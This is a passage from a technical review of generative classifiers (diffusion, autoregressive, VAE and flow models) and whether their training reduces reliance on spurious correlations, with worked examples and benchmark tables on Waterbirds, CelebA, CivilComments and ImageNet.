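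*BiGain* (2026) reduces the computation in each pass by compressing the tokens that a diffusion network processes, and is designed to preserve both image generation and classification. It still compares the classes one by one and uses the same staged elimination, so the total computation still depends on the number of classes.

### Language models and the class token

An autoregressive language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these predictions, so no approximation is necessary. To make the model depend on the class, Li and colleagues change only the beginning of the sequence. Language models normally start every text with the same special token. Li and colleagues add one new token per class to the vocabulary and start each training text with the token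 for its correct class. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

The rest of the training is ordinary language modeling. To classify a new text, the classifier runs the model once with each class token and chooses the class that gives the text the highest total log-probability. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, has two classes, so each comment takes two passes. Putting the class token at the end of the text instead would give a pseudo-generative classifier, which predicts the label in one pass.

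Suppose the comment is "what a stupid idea" and the model assigns these invented probabilities:

| Token | After the "toxic" token | After the "non-toxic" token |
|---|---|---|
| what | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| stupid | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| idea | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −12.02 | −13.63 |

The comment is five times as probable under "toxic", so the classifier chooses that label. Most of the difference comes from "stupid", which is 7.5 times as probable in a toxic comment. The word "what" slightly favors the other label. The words "a" and "idea" have the same probability under both classes and don't affect the decision, although the model had to learn to predict them too.

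### When the class prior changes the answer

The example compares only the likelihoods, which amounts to assuming that toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. If only one comment in ten is toxic, the prior reverses the answer, as it did for the bird with the hooked bill:

toxic: 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 0.60 × 10⁻⁶
non-toxic: 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁶

The probability that the comment is toxic falls from 0.83 to 0.36. With this prior, a text has to be more than nine times as probable under "toxic" as under "non-toxic" to be labeled toxic. In natural logarithms, the prior adds a fixed 2.2 in favor of "non-toxic". The log-likelihoods of a long text under the two labels can easily differ by more than that, so the prior matters mostly for short or ambiguous inputs.

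Li and colleagues' general algorithm includes the class prior p(y), but the rules they describe for images and text omit it and choose the class with the lowest loss. If the likelihoods are accurate, including the prior gives the highest average accuracy when the classes are as common in the test data as in training, while omitting it gives the highest class-balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the per-class accuracies. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy to select their models.

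The prior can also affect a comparison of robustness. A discriminative model trained by plain ERM learns the class frequencies, so it favors the common class when the input is ambiguous. A generative classifier without a prior lacks this preference, so it will tend to do better on rare classes, which may include minority groups such as the blond men in CelebA. Some of its advantage in worst-group accuracy could therefore come from the missing prior rather than from weaker reliance on the spurious feature. Class reweighting (RWY) is a useful baseline because it removes the same preference from a discriminative model.

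If the prior is included, it has to be on the same scale as the likelihood term. In the text example, log p(y) should be added to the sum of the token log-probabilities, because adding it to their average would give it four times its proper weight. Including the prior is harder for Diffusion Classifier, because its average error is no longer on the scale of a log-likelihood after the change of weights. This would require restoring that scale or estimating a suitable multiplier on validation data.

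### Faster likelihoods for images

The chain of token probabilities also works for images once an encoder has turned the image into a sequence of tokens. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) builds a classifier on visual autoregressive (VAR) modeling, which represents an image as a series of token grids of increasing resolution. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the class, so a single pass per class gives the likelihood of all 680 tokens.

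The plain version of this classifier reached 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Chen and colleagues traced part of the error to the encoder. When they slightly perturbed the encoded image, the resulting image looked almost the same, but 69% of the tokens changed, and the estimated likelihood changed with them. They therefore combined the likelihoods of ten perturbed copies, which raised accuracy to 88.3%.

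Ranking the classes by the coarse grids first saves computation. The first five grids contain only 55 tokens, about 8% of the total, but are often enough to separate classes that look very different. The full procedure uses six grids to choose ten candidate classes, all the grids to reduce these to three, and three perturbed copies to choose the final class.

The final version, A-VARC⁺, is also fine-tuned to raise an image's likelihood under its correct label and lower it under a wrong one. Lowering the likelihood under wrong labels makes A-VARC⁺ a less pure test of generative training.

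Chen and colleagues measured cost in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations, per image:

| Classifier on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1% | 9.2 |
| A-VARC⁺ | 89.3% | 4,649 |
| Plain VAR classifier | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| Diffusion, 25 noises per class | 86.3% | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3% | 415,056 |

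A-VARC⁺ needs 89 times less computation than the two-stage diffusion classifier, mainly because it makes fewer passes through the model, and is one percentage point less accurate. By these figures, one pass takes about 141 GFLOPs for the plain VAR classifier and about 115 for the diffusion model, but the diffusion classifier makes 25 passes for every class and then 225 more for each of the five classes that remain. A-VARC⁺ still needs more than 1,100 times as much computation as ResNet-50. It also did not show the robustness to distribution shift that others have reported for diffusion classifiers.

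The normalizing flow in the table is an invertible network that maps each image to a point in a space where every class is a Gaussian cluster. It classifies the image by that point's distance from the clusters, which is fast, but its accuracy is far lower.

### Good classification without good samples

A model can classify well even if it generates poor images. For the correct answer, p(x|y) only has to be higher under the right class than under the others, and it can be very low under all of them. Li and colleagues show this with a mixture. Take any generative classifier p(x|y) and an unrelated distribution p_other(x), for example one that produces only visual noise, and combine them:

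p̃(x|y) = λ·p(x|y) + (1 − λ)·p_other(x), with λ between 0 and 1

The second term is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class has the highest likelihood. Suppose p(x|y) is 4 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", p_other(x) is 2, and λ = 0.01. The mixture gives 0.04 + 1.98 = 2.02 for "waterbird" and 0.01 + 1.98 = 1.99 for "landbird". The prediction is still "waterbird", even though 99% of the images this model generates come from p_other.

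In this example, the mixture preserves the answer when the priors are equal, but it lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.80 to 0.504. When the priors are unequal, it can change the answer. If 30% of the birds are waterbirds, the original model still predicts "waterbird", because 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 is more than 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The mixture predicts "landbird", because 2.02 × 0.3 = 0.61 is less than 1.99 × 0.7 = 1.39.

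Li and colleagues also found that image quality was a poor guide to accuracy when they trained a diffusion model on CelebA. An early version of the model produced faces with obvious flaws but already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90%. Validation loss was a much better guide, with accuracy rising as the loss fell during training. On Waterbirds, the validation loss eventually increased because of overfitting, and accuracy declined.

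Samples can still reveal some of what a model has learned. Li and colleagues generated a face for the "blond" class from the same starting noise at several points in training, and the last version showed a blond man. They conclude that the model had come to link hair color and gender less strongly. But one starting noise is weak evidence, and as the mixture shows, a model's samples can come largely from a component that has no influence on its classifications.

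The link between loss and accuracy held within single training runs, but it need not hold between models of different sizes. Chen and colleagues compared four sizes of the plain VAR classifier. From the smallest to the largest, FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, improved from 12.0 to 5.3, but accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 83.3% to 65.0%. The larger models were better at predicting the fine grids from the coarse ones even when given the wrong label, so the likelihood rose under both the correct and the incorrect classes, and the label made less difference. Fine-tuning with wrong labels improved accuracy at every size, but the largest model still reached only 71.6%.

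## What changes when the model must explain the whole input

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and rearranging it connects the two training objectives:

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

Generative training raises the left side. On the right, log p(y|x) is what discriminative training raises, and log p(y) depends only on how common each class is. The generative objective therefore adds only log p(x), the log-probability of the input regardless of its class. It isn't obvious why a term without the label should make a classifier less dependent on shortcuts.

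### With unlimited data, both approaches use the spurious feature

Let p be the true distribution of the training data and p_θ the model's estimate of it. Averaged over unlimited data, the two losses are

discriminative loss = H(y|x) + average of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_θ(y|x) )
generative loss = H(x|y) + average of KL( p(x|y) ‖ p_θ(x|y) )

H is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two are the same. With enough flexibility, a discriminative model therefore learns the true p(y|x), and a generative model learns the true p(x|y), which Bayes' rule turns into the same p(y|x).

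That shared answer relies on the spurious feature to the extent that it helps predict the label. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a photograph shows a blurred bird whose visible features are three times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird. Based on the bird alone, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.75. If the background is land, which occurs with 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, the odds of "waterbird" become 3 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.16, and the probability falls to 0.14. A perfect classifier of either kind would answer "landbird". On test data where both backgrounds are equally common in each class, that answer would be wrong for three out of four such photographs.

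Any advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from finite data, from optimization or from the form of the model. With finite data, many different classifiers fit the training set, and the two objectives can lead to different ones. Optimization matters because gradient descent may learn some features long before others. The form of the model matters when no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution. Minimizing the generative loss can then make p(y|x) worse if it improves p(x) enough. For example, a change that raises log p(x) by 1 and lowers log p(y|x) by 0.5 reduces the generative loss by 0.5.

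The generative approach can be at a disadvantage when its model is too restricted to represent the true distribution. *Implicit Modeling* (2016) points out that discriminative training can still recover that distribution when labeled data is abundant.

### What the shortcut leaves unlearned

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on optimization. A discriminative model can bring its loss close to zero on the majority examples with the spurious feature alone, whereas a generative model still has the rest of the input to account for. To see the difference, split the input into a spurious feature s and a core feature c:

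log p(s, c|y) = log p(s|y) + log p(c|s, y)

In Waterbirds, the first term is the log-probability of the background given the type of bird. The second is the log-probability of the bird's appearance given its type and the background. Fitting the first term perfectly does not reduce the loss from the second.

The earlier two-feature example shows the size of the effect. As before, c always equals y and s equals y in 95% of the examples, and here all three are either +1 or −1. Write σ(a) for 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which turns any number into a probability. The generative model has one weight for each feature:

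p(s|y) = σ(v·s·y)
p(c|s, y) = σ(w·c·y)

When the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(y|s, c) = σ(y·(v·s + w·c)). This is logistic regression on the same two features, so the generative and discriminative models can represent the same decision rules and differ only in their training loss.

Suppose each model has learned the shortcut, so that σ(v) = 0.95, but has not yet learned anything about the core feature, so that w = 0. The gradients on w are then:

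| Example | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Minority | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average over the data | 0.095 | 0.50 |

A majority example's gradient on the core weight is ten times as large under the generative loss. This gradient shrinks only as w grows, that is, as the model learns the core feature.

In the identity, log p(y|x) contributes 0.05 to the gradient for a majority example, just as in the discriminative model, and the extra 0.45 comes from log p(x). That term has no label in it, but the generative model computes p(x) by averaging its class-conditional likelihoods over the classes. Waterbirds and water usually appear together, and this small model can represent that only by linking both to the class.

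A larger network has other ways to represent it. It could predict the bird directly from the background, for example with

p(c|s, y) = σ(c·(u·s + w·y))

If the network learns this direct link first, so that σ(u) = 0.95 while w is still zero, the average gradient on w is 0.095, the same as in the discriminative model. In the majority examples, the background then predicts the bird well enough that the label adds little. So the argument works only if the network does not learn to predict the core feature from the spurious one before it links the core feature to the class.

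### Learning a feature and using it

The network with the direct link has learned something about the core feature, since it predicts the bird from the background with 95% confidence. But it doesn't use the core feature to classify. The decision depends on how the likelihood differs between the classes:

log [ p(x|y=1) / p(x|y=−1) ] = log [ p(s|y=1) / p(s|y=−1) ] + log [ p(c|s, y=1) / p(c|s, y=−1) ]

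If the model gives the bird's appearance the same probability under both classes, the last term is zero and only the background affects the answer.

Even a model that links the core feature to the class may not rely on it enough. For a waterbird on land, the background contributes log 19 = 2.94 in favor of "landbird". If the model gives the bird's appearance a probability of 0.90 under "waterbird" and 0.10 under "landbird", the bird contributes log 9 = 2.20 in favor of "waterbird", and the classifier gets the example wrong. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the bird contributes 4.60, and the classifier gets it right. The two features balance at 0.95 and 0.05, where, under the model, the bird is exactly as reliable as the background.

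Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect a generative classifier to learn both kinds of feature and then give more weight to the one that agrees with the label more consistently, a claim they test with Gaussian data. The training-signal argument explains why the classifier would learn both kinds, but not why it would give more weight to the more consistent one.

### Earlier evidence from question answering

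Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, had already made the training-signal argument for models that answer questions about a passage. A discriminative loss provides little training signal once any clue makes the answer likely. One of their examples asks which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had been changed to accommodate the Mexican authorities. The passage names only one producer, so a model can answer correctly from the word "producer" alone. Their model instead learns the probability of the question given the answer and the passage, so it has to predict every word of the question.

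They tested this on deliberately biased parts of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In the training questions, the answer was a number, a date or a person, and the passage contained only one item of that type. In the test questions, the passage contained several, so finding an item of the right type was no longer enough. Each training and test set had roughly 1,000 questions. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

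| Method | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of the right type in the passage | 29.4 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF (discriminative) | 33.0 | 35.4 | 30.1 |
| QANet (discriminative) | 32.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Generative model, ignoring the question | 37.2 | 35.6 | 32.6 |
| Generative model | 58.5 | 64.7 | 53.1 |

The discriminative models did little better than rules that don't use the question. The generative model did much better, but it also had a different architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. Lewis and Fan came closer to isolating it in a separate comparison on ordinary SQuAD data, using their own architecture throughout. It reached 64.5% with discriminative training alone, 72.3% with generative training alone, and 76.8% with generative training followed by discriminative fine-tuning.

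The fine-tuning addressed a weakness of the generative loss. Generative training pairs each question only with its correct answer. Lewis and Fan warn that the model can overfit as a language model, predicting questions well without using the answer. In the notation above, it would learn p(x) without linking x to y.

### A theoretical comparison of what networks learn

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, prove a related result for small two-layer networks. One part of each input contains a fixed signal vector for its class, and the other contains random noise unrelated to the class. They measure how strongly the trained weights align with the signal and with the noise in individual training examples. Aligning with that noise is a way to memorize examples.

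How much a network learns of the signal versus the noise depends on n·SNR², where n is the number of training examples and SNR is the ratio of signal strength to noise strength. A network trained to classify shifts sharply between the two. When n·SNR² is above a certain constant, it learns the signal and hardly any of the noise. When n·SNR² is below a smaller constant, it fits the training set through the noise and hardly learns the signal. In a network trained to remove noise, as diffusion models are, the ratio of signal learning to noise learning changes gradually, in proportion to n·SNR². When n·SNR² is close to 1, this network learns both to a similar degree.

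This result supports the idea that denoising spreads learning across more of the input, but it provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the noise in this setting is unrelated to the label, whereas a spurious feature predicts it. The theorem's diffusion network receives no class label, so it cannot serve as a generative classifier. The proof also requires the data's dimension to exceed roughly the seventh power of the number of training examples, and ordinary image datasets have far fewer dimensions than that.

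### Gradient norms on CivilComments

To check whether majority examples really go on contributing, Li and colleagues measured gradients during training on CivilComments. For each comment they computed the length of the gradient of its loss with respect to all the model's parameters:

‖∇_θ L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖

Li and colleagues averaged this separately over the majority group and a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. The two models' raw gradients are not comparable because their architectures and losses differ, so they divided each model's values by its own majority-group average at epoch 5. A value of 2 means twice that average.

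In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient quickly vanished, while the minority group's started high and eventually decayed. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients stayed very similar and grew slightly over training. Li and colleagues conclude that the generative objective helps the model learn more from examples both with and without the spurious feature.

The discriminative half of this result is good evidence that a model trained with cross-entropy stops learning from majority examples. The generative half is weaker evidence because, as Li and colleagues note, the likelihood of a single data point can always be increased, so the gradient from a single example never reaches zero.

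For example, suppose 70 of 100 coin tosses are heads, and a model with one parameter learns the probability of heads, again through σ. At the best estimate, 0.7, each head still contributes a gradient of size 0.3 that pushes the parameter up, and each tail contributes one of size 0.7 that pushes it down. These gradients cancel, so training is finished, yet their average size is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Something similar happens in a language model at every word, because most sentences could have continued differently. By contrast, a discriminative model that fits its training labels perfectly can bring all its individual gradients close to zero at once.

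A gradient that persists also doesn't reveal what the model is learning. Since the class prior is fixed, the identity splits the gradient into two parts:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

For a comment that the generative model already classifies with confidence, the second part is close to zero, so nearly all the remaining gradient comes from log p(x). That gradient could strengthen the link between the core feature and the class, as in the small model with two weights. It could also improve the prediction of spelling, grammar and common phrases, which are much the same in toxic and non-toxic comments. A model with the weakness that Lewis and Fan describe would have large gradients on every example but hardly use the label.

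A more direct test would track the difference between the two class-conditional log-likelihoods on minority examples while the model trains only on majority examples. If that difference moved toward the correct class, the model would be learning something about the core feature from the majority examples.

### Moving the class token to the end

If learning p(x) helps only by giving a network better features, a discriminative model that also learns to predict its input should get the same benefit. Pretraining on unlabeled text works roughly this way. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by moving the class token from the beginning of each comment to the end. The network then predicts the words before seeing the class, so it learns p(x) from the words and p(y|x) from the final token.

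They trained the same autoregressive architecture, with the same number of parameters, in three ways:

| Training objective | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x): predict only the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| p(x) and p(y\|x): predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| p(x\|y): predict the text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) made almost no difference. Putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points and lowered ID accuracy by about 12. These results count against the hypothesis that modeling the text helps only by producing better general-purpose features, at least when the text is the training set. They don't test pretraining on a much larger collection. Neither the architecture nor the number of parameters explains the gap between these three models.

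At first sight, the result seems to contradict the identity. The second and third objectives are two ways of factoring the same joint probability:

p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Apart from the constant log p(y), the losses are therefore the same for any single joint distribution, but the two networks represent joint distributions differently. With the label at the end, the network predicts the text and the label through separate outputs. These outputs share most of their weights, but nothing forces them to agree in the way Bayes' rule requires. The network can learn that a comment mentioning a certain group is probably toxic without changing its prediction of any word.

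When the label comes first, the network has no separate label predictor. Its p(y|x) follows from the probabilities it assigns to the words under each class, so its classifications can change only if those probabilities change. To classify the invented comment "what a stupid idea" differently, for instance, it would have to assign a different probability to "stupid" or some other word after one of the class tokens.

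*Exponential Family Hybrid Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010) describes an older model by Lasserre and colleagues that makes this difference adjustable. One set of parameters determines p(y|x), another determines p(x), and a prior distribution controls how similar the two sets should be. The model is generative if the sets are identical and discriminative if they are independent, in which case learning p(x) has no effect on the labels. The network with the label at the end lies between these extremes because it shares weights without being tied by Bayes' rule, and on CivilComments, sharing weights alone did not help.

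The 26-point gap probably overstates the benefit of generative training. The discriminative model in this comparison was weak for the task. The ERM baseline in the main experiments, an encoder that reads the whole comment in both directions, reached 53.3% on the worst group. The generative rule also omits the class prior, which may account for another part of the gap. Because most of the comments are non-toxic, omitting the prior would raise accuracy on toxic comments and lower average accuracy, which matches the pattern in the table. The ranking is also in dispute, since Kasa and colleagues found that putting the label last usually gave better worst-group accuracy on the same dataset.

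### Model size

The image experiments compare different architectures. The diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, so the generative classifier might be more robust only because it is larger. To test this, Li and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, each with four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay. The larger networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. Going from 50 to 101 layers helped on FMoW, but going to 152 did not.

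Even the largest of these ResNets is several times smaller than the diffusion model, so the test shows only that discriminative accuracy had stopped improving within the range of sizes tested. On text, the discriminative encoder is the larger model, with 67 million parameters compared with the generative model's 42 million.

Greater size did not always help the generative models either. Larger models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, both in-distribution and under the shift. But on Camelyon17, a small diffusion model had clearly higher OOD accuracy than one 5.5 times as large, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Size therefore cannot be the general reason for the generative classifier's robustness.

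### The pretrained image encoder

Li and colleagues trained their diffusion models from scratch, but the encoder that compresses each image beforehand was a publicly released network already trained on other images. The discriminative models were trained without the help of a pretrained encoder.

To remove this advantage, they replaced the encoder with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarizing data with a few numbers. They divided each image into a 32 × 32 grid of patches. A patch has 8 × 8 pixels in three colors, or 192 numbers, and PCA reduces these to the four combinations that capture most of the variation. They fitted the PCA separately on each training set, so no outside data entered, and trained a new diffusion model on the result. Li and colleagues report these accuracies:

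| Dataset and measure | Pretrained encoder | PCA patches |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ID | 96.8% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 79.4% | 61.7% |
| CelebA, ID | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| CelebA, worst group | 69.4% | 71.1% |
| Camelyon17, ID | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Camelyon17, OOD | 90.8% | 93.8% |

They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect in either direction. That is fair for the three datasets together, and the encoder clearly doesn't explain the results on CelebA and Camelyon17. But on Waterbirds, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy fell by 17.7 points without the encoder. The best discriminative baseline there reached 32.9%, so the generative classifier's lead shrinks from about 47 points to about 29, which means more than a third of it depends on the encoder.

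There are at least two possible reasons. Waterbirds has far fewer training images than CelebA, so knowledge from other images may be more useful. Alternatively, the four PCA numbers may lose details of the bird that the pretrained encoder keeps. Training the same type of encoder from scratch on Waterbirds would help separate these explanations.

### A pretrained discriminative model

In the last control, Li and colleagues gave the discriminative classifier the advantage of pretraining. They took a ResNet-50 trained to classify the 1.2 million labeled images of ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CelebA, and compared it with their diffusion model trained from scratch. Pretraining improved the ResNet, but the generative classifier still had higher effective robustness, meaning higher worst-group accuracy at a similar ID accuracy.

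Li and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, and it covers only CelebA, which is not the dataset where outside images made the most difference to the generative classifier. A pretrained ResNet might close more of the gap on Waterbirds, where Pham and colleagues found that larger pretrained discriminative models did consistently better on the worst group.

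## How a generative model can still classify by the shortcut

A model can learn the whole input and still classify mostly by the shortcut. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reported that generative classifiers failed about as badly as discriminative ones once a spurious correlation was reversed. They attributed this to how little information it takes to encode a shortcut. The likelihood can cause two more problems, because most of it concerns details unrelated to the class, and because a model that doesn't capture the dependence between pixels counts the same cue many times.

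### A shortcut is cheap to encode

Yang and colleagues used variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from that code. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and the amount of information in the code. Together, the two penalties give a lower bound on log p(x), much like the one for diffusion models.

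One experiment tested what information a discriminative classifier keeps. A blue square of 10 × 10 pixels was added to 90% of the portraits of blond people in CelebA, and a network was trained to recognize blond hair. A separate decoder was then trained to reconstruct the portraits from the network's hidden layer. In the reconstructions, the square was sharp, but the faces with the square looked much alike and did not resemble the originals. The network had kept the square and discarded most of the face. It focused on the square most when the hidden layer was smallest.

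A model that has to reconstruct the whole image cannot discard the face, so one might expect it to rely less on the square. Yang and colleagues tested this on the portraits and on a version of Colored MNIST with two classes and two colors. In the training digits, the color agrees with the label 90% of the time and the shape 75% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | Digits, color as in training | Digits, color reversed | Faces, square on blond people | Faces, no square | Faces, square on everyone else |
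|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8 | 17.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 4.5 |
| VAE and classifier trained together | 89.0 | 13.2 | 99.7 | 89.5 | 4.7 |
| VAE first, then a classifier on its code | 89.7 | 11.4 | 99.6 | 91.5 | 9.9 |
| Class-conditional VAE | – | – | 93.5 | 61.2 | 4.0 |
| JTT | 63.2 | 63.8 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 6.5 |
| Chroma-VAE | 72.5 | 72.4 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 87.2 |

Learning to reconstruct the image hardly helped. However, the training data in both tests favor the shortcut. On the digits, color predicts the training labels better than shape does. On the portraits, every training example with the square shows a blond person. The results therefore show that generative training does not remove a shortcut that the training data strongly support, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the core feature is more reliable. The class-conditional VAE, the only generative classifier in this report's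 sense, was also weak, with 61.2% accuracy on portraits without the square.

Chroma-VAE, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, makes use of the tendency to encode the shortcut first. It divides the latent code into two parts, z₁ and z₂, and trains in two stages:

1. Train the encoder, the decoder and a classifier together. The decoder receives both parts of the code, but the classifier receives only z₁.
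2. Discard this classifier, freeze the encoder, and train a new classifier on z₂ alone.

In the first stage, the loss is

loss = −(bound on log p(x), using z₁ and z₂) − λ·log p(y|z₁)

where λ sets the weight of classification. The shortcut is the cheapest information that predicts the label, so it ends up in z₁. The decoder still needs the rest of the image, which goes into z₂. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced one part of the code with random numbers and decoded the result. When they kept z₁, the decoder produced many different faces, all with the square. When they kept z₂, the faces closely resembled the original, but the square was sometimes there and sometimes not.

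On the digits, Chroma-VAE came close to 75%, the highest accuracy that shape alone allows. Yang and colleagues also tried harder tasks. For the first three in the next table, they removed every minority example from the training set, so that the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. For the fourth, they combined 20,000 chest X-rays from two collections. In one collection 90% of the images were negative for pneumonia, and in the other 90% were positive, so a classifier could use traces of the X-ray machine. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent:

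| Task (and shortcut) | ERM | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (gender) | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| Attractiveness (smile) | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| Coat or dress (a digit beside it) | 50.4 / 0.6 | 50.6 / 0.8 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
| Pneumonia (source of the X-ray) | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

Chroma-VAE does not need minority examples, whereas JTT works by finding and repeating them, and the first three tasks have none. On the X-rays, Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy rose but its average accuracy fell by 25 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the VAE's failure to capture all the useful detail.

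The method assumes that the shortcut takes less information to encode than the core feature. If the core feature were simpler, it would end up in z₁, and the new classifier would have to use the shortcut. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds like those in Waterbirds can contain a lot of information. They suggest stronger generative models, such as diffusion models, as the next step.

Li and colleagues later trained ordinary class-conditional diffusion models, without a divided code. These had higher worst-group accuracy than the discriminative baselines on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the 2022 conclusion does not hold for generative classifiers in general. The stronger model may not be the only reason for the different result, since the standard training sets for both tasks contain minority examples.

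### Most of the likelihood has nothing to do with the class

The log-likelihood of an image adds up contributions from every pixel, and the label can account for only a tiny part of the total. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, point out that with C classes, knowing the label improves the average log-likelihood by at most log C. They trained normalizing flows, the invertible networks described earlier, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which log C is 3.3 bits. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, and their basic model needed 3.47 bits per value, or about 10,700 bits per photograph. Ignoring the label would therefore worsen this total by at most about 0.03%. The basic model classified only 56.8% of the photographs correctly.

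A feature can contribute little to the total log-likelihood and still decide the class, because everything that is equally probable under all the classes cancels out. With ten classes, a log-likelihood lead of 13.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) over every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence, even if the log-likelihoods themselves are in the thousands. Fetaya and colleagues give this lead as about 6, its value in base-10 logarithms.

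The problem is that modeling errors may not cancel. Suppose a bird's appearance favors the correct class by 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats. If the model makes each of 3,072 values just 0.2% less probable under the correct class than it should, the errors add up to

3,072 × 0.002 = 6.1 nats

and the classifier chooses the wrong class.

Errors of this kind can arise simply because one class has fewer training images. Suppose each value is an independent Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the same true mean in both classes, so that it provides no information about the class. If the model estimates the mean separately for each class from n images, the squared error of the estimate averages 1/n, which lowers the expected log-likelihood of a new image by

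3,072 × 1/(2n)

This is 6.1 nats for a class with 250 images and 0.6 nats for a class with 2,500. The rarer class has a 5.5-nat disadvantage before the classifier uses any relevant evidence. Pixels in real images depend strongly on one another, so a model that captures this dependence has fewer separate errors to add up.

Adding up errors over the image also favors whatever covers a large area. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* tested a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with images of two to five objects, one of them clearly larger than the rest. The classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. When the changed object was small, the large object, which was the same in both captions, could dominate the total error and hide the difference. The diffusion classifier was much more susceptible to this than OpenCLIP, a discriminative model with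 the same text encoder, and lost far more accuracy when the background changed. The test also varied the order of the objects in the caption, so size was not the only factor. The diffusion model had learned from captioned images in general, not from labeled examples of these classes.

### The trade-off between likelihood and accuracy

One remedy is to give classification more weight. Fetaya and colleagues trained a second model with the loss

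loss = −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR10, this makes the classification term count 3,072 times as much relative to the likelihood. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 83.2%, while the cost of describing an image rose from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per value. The increase amounts to roughly 215 bits per image, far more than the 3.3 bits that the label can save. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training would therefore prefer the less accurate classifier. Fetaya and colleagues saw similar behavior in an autoregressive image model, so the problem is not limited to flows.

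Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, measured the trade-off on ImageNet. They also used a flow, with a loss that has one term for modeling the image and one for separating the classes. A setting called β controls the weight of the second term:

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per value (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (no classification) | – | 2.59 |
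| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| Classification term only | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – |

A perfect joint model would have both the best likelihood and the best possible accuracy, so the trade-off comes from the limits of these networks. Those limits are large compared with the information in the label. Going from β = 0 to β = 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 1.75 bits for each of an image's 150,528 values, or about 263,000 bits per image, while a label for one of 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits.

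Mackowiak and colleagues found that the generative term did not improve robustness when they added noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images. On their measure of error under corruption, where lower is better, the model with β = 1 scored 98.5, the one trained only to classify scored 83.4, and ResNet-50 scored 78.2. This shows that a better likelihood need not lead to better accuracy on shifted data, but it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because corruptions are not spurious correlations.

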